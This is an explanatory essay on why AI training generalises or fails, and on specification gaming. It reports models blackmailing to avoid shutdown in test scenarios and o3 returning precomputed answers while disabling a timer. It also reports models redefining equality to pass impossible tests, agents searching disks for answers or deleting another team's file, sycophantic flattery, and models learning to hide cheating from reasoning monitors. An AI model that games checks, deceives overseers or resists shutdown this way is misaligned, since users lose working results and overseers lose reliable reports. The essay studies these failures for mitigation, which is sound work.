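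It is harder to explain why the effect is so broad, since the training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "behave maliciously". Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that the narrower rule is harder to teach. They trained models on bad medical advice, and could confine the bad advice to medicine only by penalising changes to the model's answers on other topics. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the bad behaviour spread. The broad rule also fitted the examples with a smaller change to the network, and was less affected by random disturbances.

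A likely reason is that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing already has a concept of a malicious character. Strengthening that concept may take less change than learning a new rule that applies only to code or medicine. Researchers at OpenAI found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active on quotations from morally questionable people and became more active in the misaligned models. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the misalignment.

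In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) continued the search for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule for one narrow set of examples, hoping the model would learn a different rule. They found no strong case in which it fitted the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They could also predict how badly a model would answer particular questions after the narrow training from the original model's activity on those questions. The bad behaviour is therefore uneven, and where it appears depends partly on the concepts the model already had.

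In the factory that sorted rubes from bleggs, the robot seemed equally likely to learn any rule that fitted the records. These experiments suggest that a real network is much more likely to learn some rules than others. That could help a designer whose intended rule is among the likelier ones, but it makes the network's existing concepts as important as the training examples.

### Teaching reasons to Claude

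Good behaviour does not always generalise as easily as malicious behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing such behaviour, using three tests in which a model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

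They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such scenarios while instructing the model to think carefully about its values, and removed the instructions before training on the responses. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it more often explained why. After this training, the rate fell to about 3%.

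Both sets of examples showed the same good behaviour, so the improvement must have come from something else in the responses. Limiting every set to 8,000 examples gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain it. The most obvious difference is the reasons given in the responses, but the better responses may also have differed in tone or care, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

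In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule for a worthwhile purpose, and the assistant gave advice but faced no temptation itself. Training on 3 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of these examples worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests. Claude had revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

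The two methods differed more on a separate audit that covered a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests had improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic had already seen a similar pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

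Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behaved admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't claim that these methods would prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn its reward.

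Training had attached some of the good conduct to a character called Claude, and the model did not always treat itself as that character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". An agent could have an accurate description of good values and still fail to act on them because it took them to be someone else's.

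### How far alignment training carries over

Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results on advice show that training doesn't always generalize poorly, but they come from three tests and one audit, mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Lindsey describes a wider range of attempts but doesn't compare methods.

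The evidence is more encouraging for problems that researchers can already measure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten such problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Anthropic notes that the study didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

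Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code can corrupt a model's behaviour on many subjects, while training on 10,000 examples of resisting temptation barely improves its resistance to temptation. One possible explanation is that the insecure code was very unlike the original model's usual behaviour, so fitting it required a large change. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the tests, so most examples of good behaviour required little change. Adding reasons gave the model something new to learn from the same actions. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

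### The generality of a principle and the level of a description

People sometimes describe the advice experiment as showing that a model should learn "high-level" values instead of "low-level" rules. This runs together two different things. A principle is more general if it applies to more situations. A description is at a higher level if it leaves out more of the detail of each situation. Either can change without the other:

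| | Applies to one evening | Applies everywhere and always |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | Keep this room at 23 °C tonight | Keep every occupied room at 23 °C |
| People's comfort | Keep tonight's guests comfortable | Keep everyone comfortable |

An agent with the rule at the top right has learned a fully general principle, so it will keep the air at 23 °C in every hospital, even when patients are shivering.

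The results of Kutasov and colleagues are mainly about generality. The advice and the test-like scenarios they used for training both described situations in terms of people, rules and deception, but the two kinds of training differed in whether the lesson carried over to situations unlike the examples. They didn't compare a principle about deception with an equally general one about, for example, which computer commands a model may run, so their results don't show which level of description produces better conduct.

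The comparison between secretly insecure code and insecure code written for a class is better evidence about the level of description. The code was the same in both cases, but what the assistant was doing to the user differed, and so did the model's later behaviour. A description of the code alone could not account for that change in behaviour. The result shows that training can take effect at the level of people and intentions, but not that it always does. Training led the Othello networks, for example, to merge boards with the same legal moves, a description suited to the training task and little else.

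The distinction affects what a designer should do when training fails to carry over to new situations. If a model has learned not to blackmail engineers but still sabotages research, more varied examples or better reasons may teach it to avoid sabotage too. If it has learned never to run the commands on a list, training it in more situations will make it follow the list more reliably, but it may still do the same harm with a command that isn't listed.

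## Recorded cases in which the goal was set at the wrong level

A model whose goal is to avoid a list of harmful commands can meet that goal and still defeat its purpose by doing harm with a command that isn't on the list. Engineers and doctors have recorded many similar failures, but only some of them came from describing the goal at the wrong level.

### A test for a failure of level

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the title phrase for behaviour that meets the letter of a goal but misses the intended outcome. To count as a failure of level, a case has to meet a third condition as well:

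1. The agent achieved the goal as stated.
2. It did not achieve the goal its designer intended.
3. The two goals describe the same situation at different levels.

The match under the thermometer meets all three conditions. The third excludes poor measures at the right level, such as the reward given to an agent that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but it also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The designers rewarded the wrong event at the right level, since finishing a race and hitting a block are both events in the game and neither is a more detailed description of the other.

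The first condition excludes goals that were stated correctly but learned wrongly, which DeepMind (2022) calls *goal misgeneralisation*. In its example, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and lost reward, so it did not achieve its stated goal.

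### A brick turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produced one. They therefore also rewarded steps along the way, giving 0.125 for moving the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for completing the stack.

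The program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table. According to the paper, the brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it, which makes the rule a bridge law between a height and a grasp. In one version, however, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues explain that this point was on the underside, so the arm flipped the brick over and collected the reward. In the comments on *Specification gaming*, one of its authors added that the reward was a fixed amount for passing 3 cm. The arm would therefore have earned no extra reward for the harder job of placing the upturned brick on top of the other one.

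This case passes the test. The brick's underside was high enough, the arm was not holding the brick, and the two goals described the same brick, one by the position of a point and the other by what the arm was doing with it. A low-level goal can still work if someone manages to complete it, like the list of all five warm arrangements in the four-molecule room. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that is still geometrical, in which the brick's top face must be above its bottom face and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. With better rewards, the arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

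In the same project, some agents held on to the brick indefinitely, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. "Grasped" described that step at the right level, but the rewards were badly timed.

Popov and colleagues also trained an arm without the smaller rewards. They started some attempts partway through a successful run by an arm that already knew the task, and the new arm learned from the reward for a finished stack alone. The low-level rewards were meant to make learning easier, and changing the starting positions did so without giving the arm a new target to exploit.

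### A hand in front of the object

Another way to avoid writing a faulty specification is to let people judge the result. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the one closer to the goal. A second program finds the reward function that best explains these choices, and the agent trains on that function. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

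The method failed when a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. They were judging a picture, which is a coarse-graining of the scene. A hand around a ball and a hand some distance in front of it can look almost the same in a picture, so comparing the clips more carefully would not have helped the evaluators tell them apart.

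The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. But the agent's goal still depended on how the scene looked, so the lines might not have helped if the hand had learned to touch the object without gripping it.

Both cases are old, and neither agent had any general knowledge of what people mean by "grasp" or "stack". A system with that knowledge might therefore avoid the same mistakes.

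### Programs that pass their tests

Recent language models have that knowledge and still fail in similar ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled a function that the scoring system needed to measure the running time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

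Code that passes its tests without solving the task is not always a failure of level. It was in o3's case, where the score was a sensor reading, much like the picture of the hand. But a program that stores the answers to ten test questions does answer those ten correctly, and it fails because it lacks generality.

Tests can also check the parts of a program when the user cares about the whole. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 30 programs, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The agents could see tests of individual features. For a database, the visible tests checked each type of command separately, while hidden tests combined several commands in one query, as the written specification required.

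Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Anthropic's Claude Code, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. In the worst cases, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. One agent produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap as reward hacking. That seems too strong, because an honest programmer who joined the parts badly would also produce a gap, and weaker models had larger gaps. Under either explanation, a nearly perfect score on the parts was poor evidence that the whole worked, which matters when choosing the level at which to define a goal.

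### How often models do it

Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in the second set overall, possibly because the model could read the entire scoring program for those tasks.

Agents also cheat more often when a correct solution can fail the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three companies' coding agents 145 programming problems with sound tests, and the agents wrote test answers into their code on 0% to 2.1% of them. They did the same on two to four (22% to 44%) of the nine problems whose tests rejected some correct solutions.

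*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for every task to contradict the instructions, so that no model could pass honestly. For example, a test might require a program that identifies prime numbers to classify 7 as not prime. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set of shorter puzzles altered in the same way. Some models redefined "equals" so that any comparison with their answer returned true.

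More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI safety company Gray Swan, tests agents in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%.

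In one of Gray Swan's examples, the goal was clearly set at the wrong level. An agent had to free up space on a disk that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent did well as measured by free megabytes, but it made the disk less useful to the people who shared it.

A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks may not carry over to harder ones. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested leading models on unseen problems in a setting where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for them, first in the project's history, then in the files that store that history, and finally across the whole disk. Most of these attempts were on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers.

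It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In the database-style tests, however, stronger models had smaller gaps.

### Changing the instructions or the reward

Better instructions can help a great deal. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of two changes on how often GPT-5 passed tests that contradicted each other:

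| Change | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Real software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Real software projects | 54% | 9% |

The loosest instructions told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Removing the words about passing the tests made little difference, and the rate on the puzzles stayed above 85%. The strictest version told the model to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification. This settled which description of the task took priority and gave the model an acceptable way to respond to a conflict. The same wording reduced o3's rate only to 33%, and the option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

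Simply forbidding cheating has worked less well. On one of METR's tasks, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results for four altered prompts. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended, 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so these prompts may have had no effect.

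*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a larger study of 22 models on computer security tasks. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But it increased cheating in four models, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

The reward used in training also matters. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In each pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger on coding tasks (301%) than on others (43%), perhaps because the training included so much code. In one non-coding task, a model could reach its sales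 quota only by recording invalid sales.

Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research taught o3 what its users wanted and what the grader would reward, then created conflicts between the two. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. Its developers had meant the grader to stand in for the user, but training had taught the model to aim at satisfying the grader.

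Developers can make the tests harder to exploit, and Rogero reports that this reduces cheating. Punishing a model when a monitor finds cheating in its written reasoning is riskier, because the model can learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. Learning to cheat on tests can also lead to wider misconduct of the kind seen in emergent misalignment, so it is worth some effort to prevent.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

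Some people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial used a control group to test whether the drugs also prevented deaths.

Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and used a portable recorder to count the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by March 1989, and a drug suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients entered the main comparison, in which they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. So the doctors knew before the comparison began that the drugs could achieve the stated goal in every patient who took part in it.

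The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives these figures after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
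| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of the others. Most of the additional deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to control, and the researchers did not know why.

The doctors in this case wanted their patients to live and targeted the heartbeat as a step towards that. A badly chosen target can therefore do harm even when nobody is looking for a loophole. An agent that wanted to help these patients, and shared the view of most heart specialists at the time, could have made the same mistake.

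The trial fits the third condition of the test only loosely. A heart recording and a statement that the patient is alive describe the same person at different levels. But the extra beats were suspected of causing later death, whereas the height of the brick was supposed to show that the arm was holding it at that moment. As with total cholesterol, the target was linked to the purpose by cause and effect, so someone could reasonably classify the trial as a case of a poor measure.

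Philosophers of science also disagree about the trial's lesson. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the standard reading, that doctors should trust measured outcomes over reasoning about how the body works. It contrasts this with the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the drug industry's money had distorted the evidence, so the episode is not a fair test of that kind of reasoning. The result also does not apply to everyone with heart trouble, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending it to patients with conditions the trial did not study.

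### Goals that were too broad

A goal can also be so high-level that an agent meets it in a way nobody wanted. The clearest recent candidate is ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that, from GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in metaphors. OpenAI had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors about such creatures when training the Nerdy personality.

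The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of these mentions, so its average response contained about 78 times as many as the average response without it. The habit also spread to other settings during training. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the faulty reward.

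This case looks more like a goal set too low than a broad goal met in an unintended way, though the second reading is possible because goblins are arguably nerdy. The model was trained on scores that were supposed to measure nerdiness and happened to favour certain words, not on the word "nerdy" itself.

Other well-known cases have the same ambiguity. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The company wanted the model to be helpful and had used approval as a measure of helpfulness. In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to promote "meaningful social interactions", which it measured largely by counting comments, shares and reactions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's researchers had warned that the change rewarded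 outrage. An angry argument produces a lot of engagement, whether or not the people involved find it meaningful.

In each case the company began with a broad word and had to turn it into something a computer could count, so people could blame a bad result on either the vague word or the crude count. An unambiguous example of a goal set at too high a level would need an agent that acted on the broad word directly. Such examples are harder to find than examples of goals set too low, such as the flipped bricks and rigged tests.

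Fewer failures of broad goals have been recorded, partly because researchers have concentrated on other cases. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that earlier public benchmarks for this behaviour focused on a narrow set of coding exploits. Failures of broad goals are also harder to prove. Anyone can see that a brick is upside down, but a user who enjoys flattery may insist that the assistant was helpful.

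### Which failures get reported

People write about failures that are surprising or funny. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020, but nobody knows how many goals designers had set in that time without trouble. The collection proves that these errors happen, but it can't show how often, or whether low-level goals fail more often than high-level ones.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) notes that most known cases in language models were discovered after the fact, in leading systems that are impractical to study under controlled conditions. Benchmarks do record the total number of attempts, but many use tasks designed to elicit reward hacking. GPT-5's 76% rate is for tasks that a program can pass only by cheating, which ordinary users rarely set. A study of real coding sessions, summarised by Rogero, found severe cases of false claims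 of success or evasion of oversight in nearly 2% of them.

Reported rates can also be too low. METR used two methods to look for cheating in one set of runs. A search for suspiciously high scores found three cases, and an AI monitor that read the transcripts found four. Two cases were on both lists, so there were five in all. The monitor had caught two of the three cases found by score. If it caught two-thirds of all cases, the total would be six, and both methods missed one. This estimate rests on very few cases, and the true total is probably higher if both methods are better at finding obvious cheating. In computer security, Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts, while earlier audits had reported 0.3% and 3.4%, though these figures did not all measure the same thing.

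The heart trial avoids some of these problems because it assigned the drugs at random and counted deaths in both groups. Its figures are good evidence about those drugs in those patients. But the trial became famous because its result was so shocking, so it is weak evidence of how often targets of this kind mislead doctors. Lowering blood pressure is also several steps removed from what patients care about, but it does prevent strokes.
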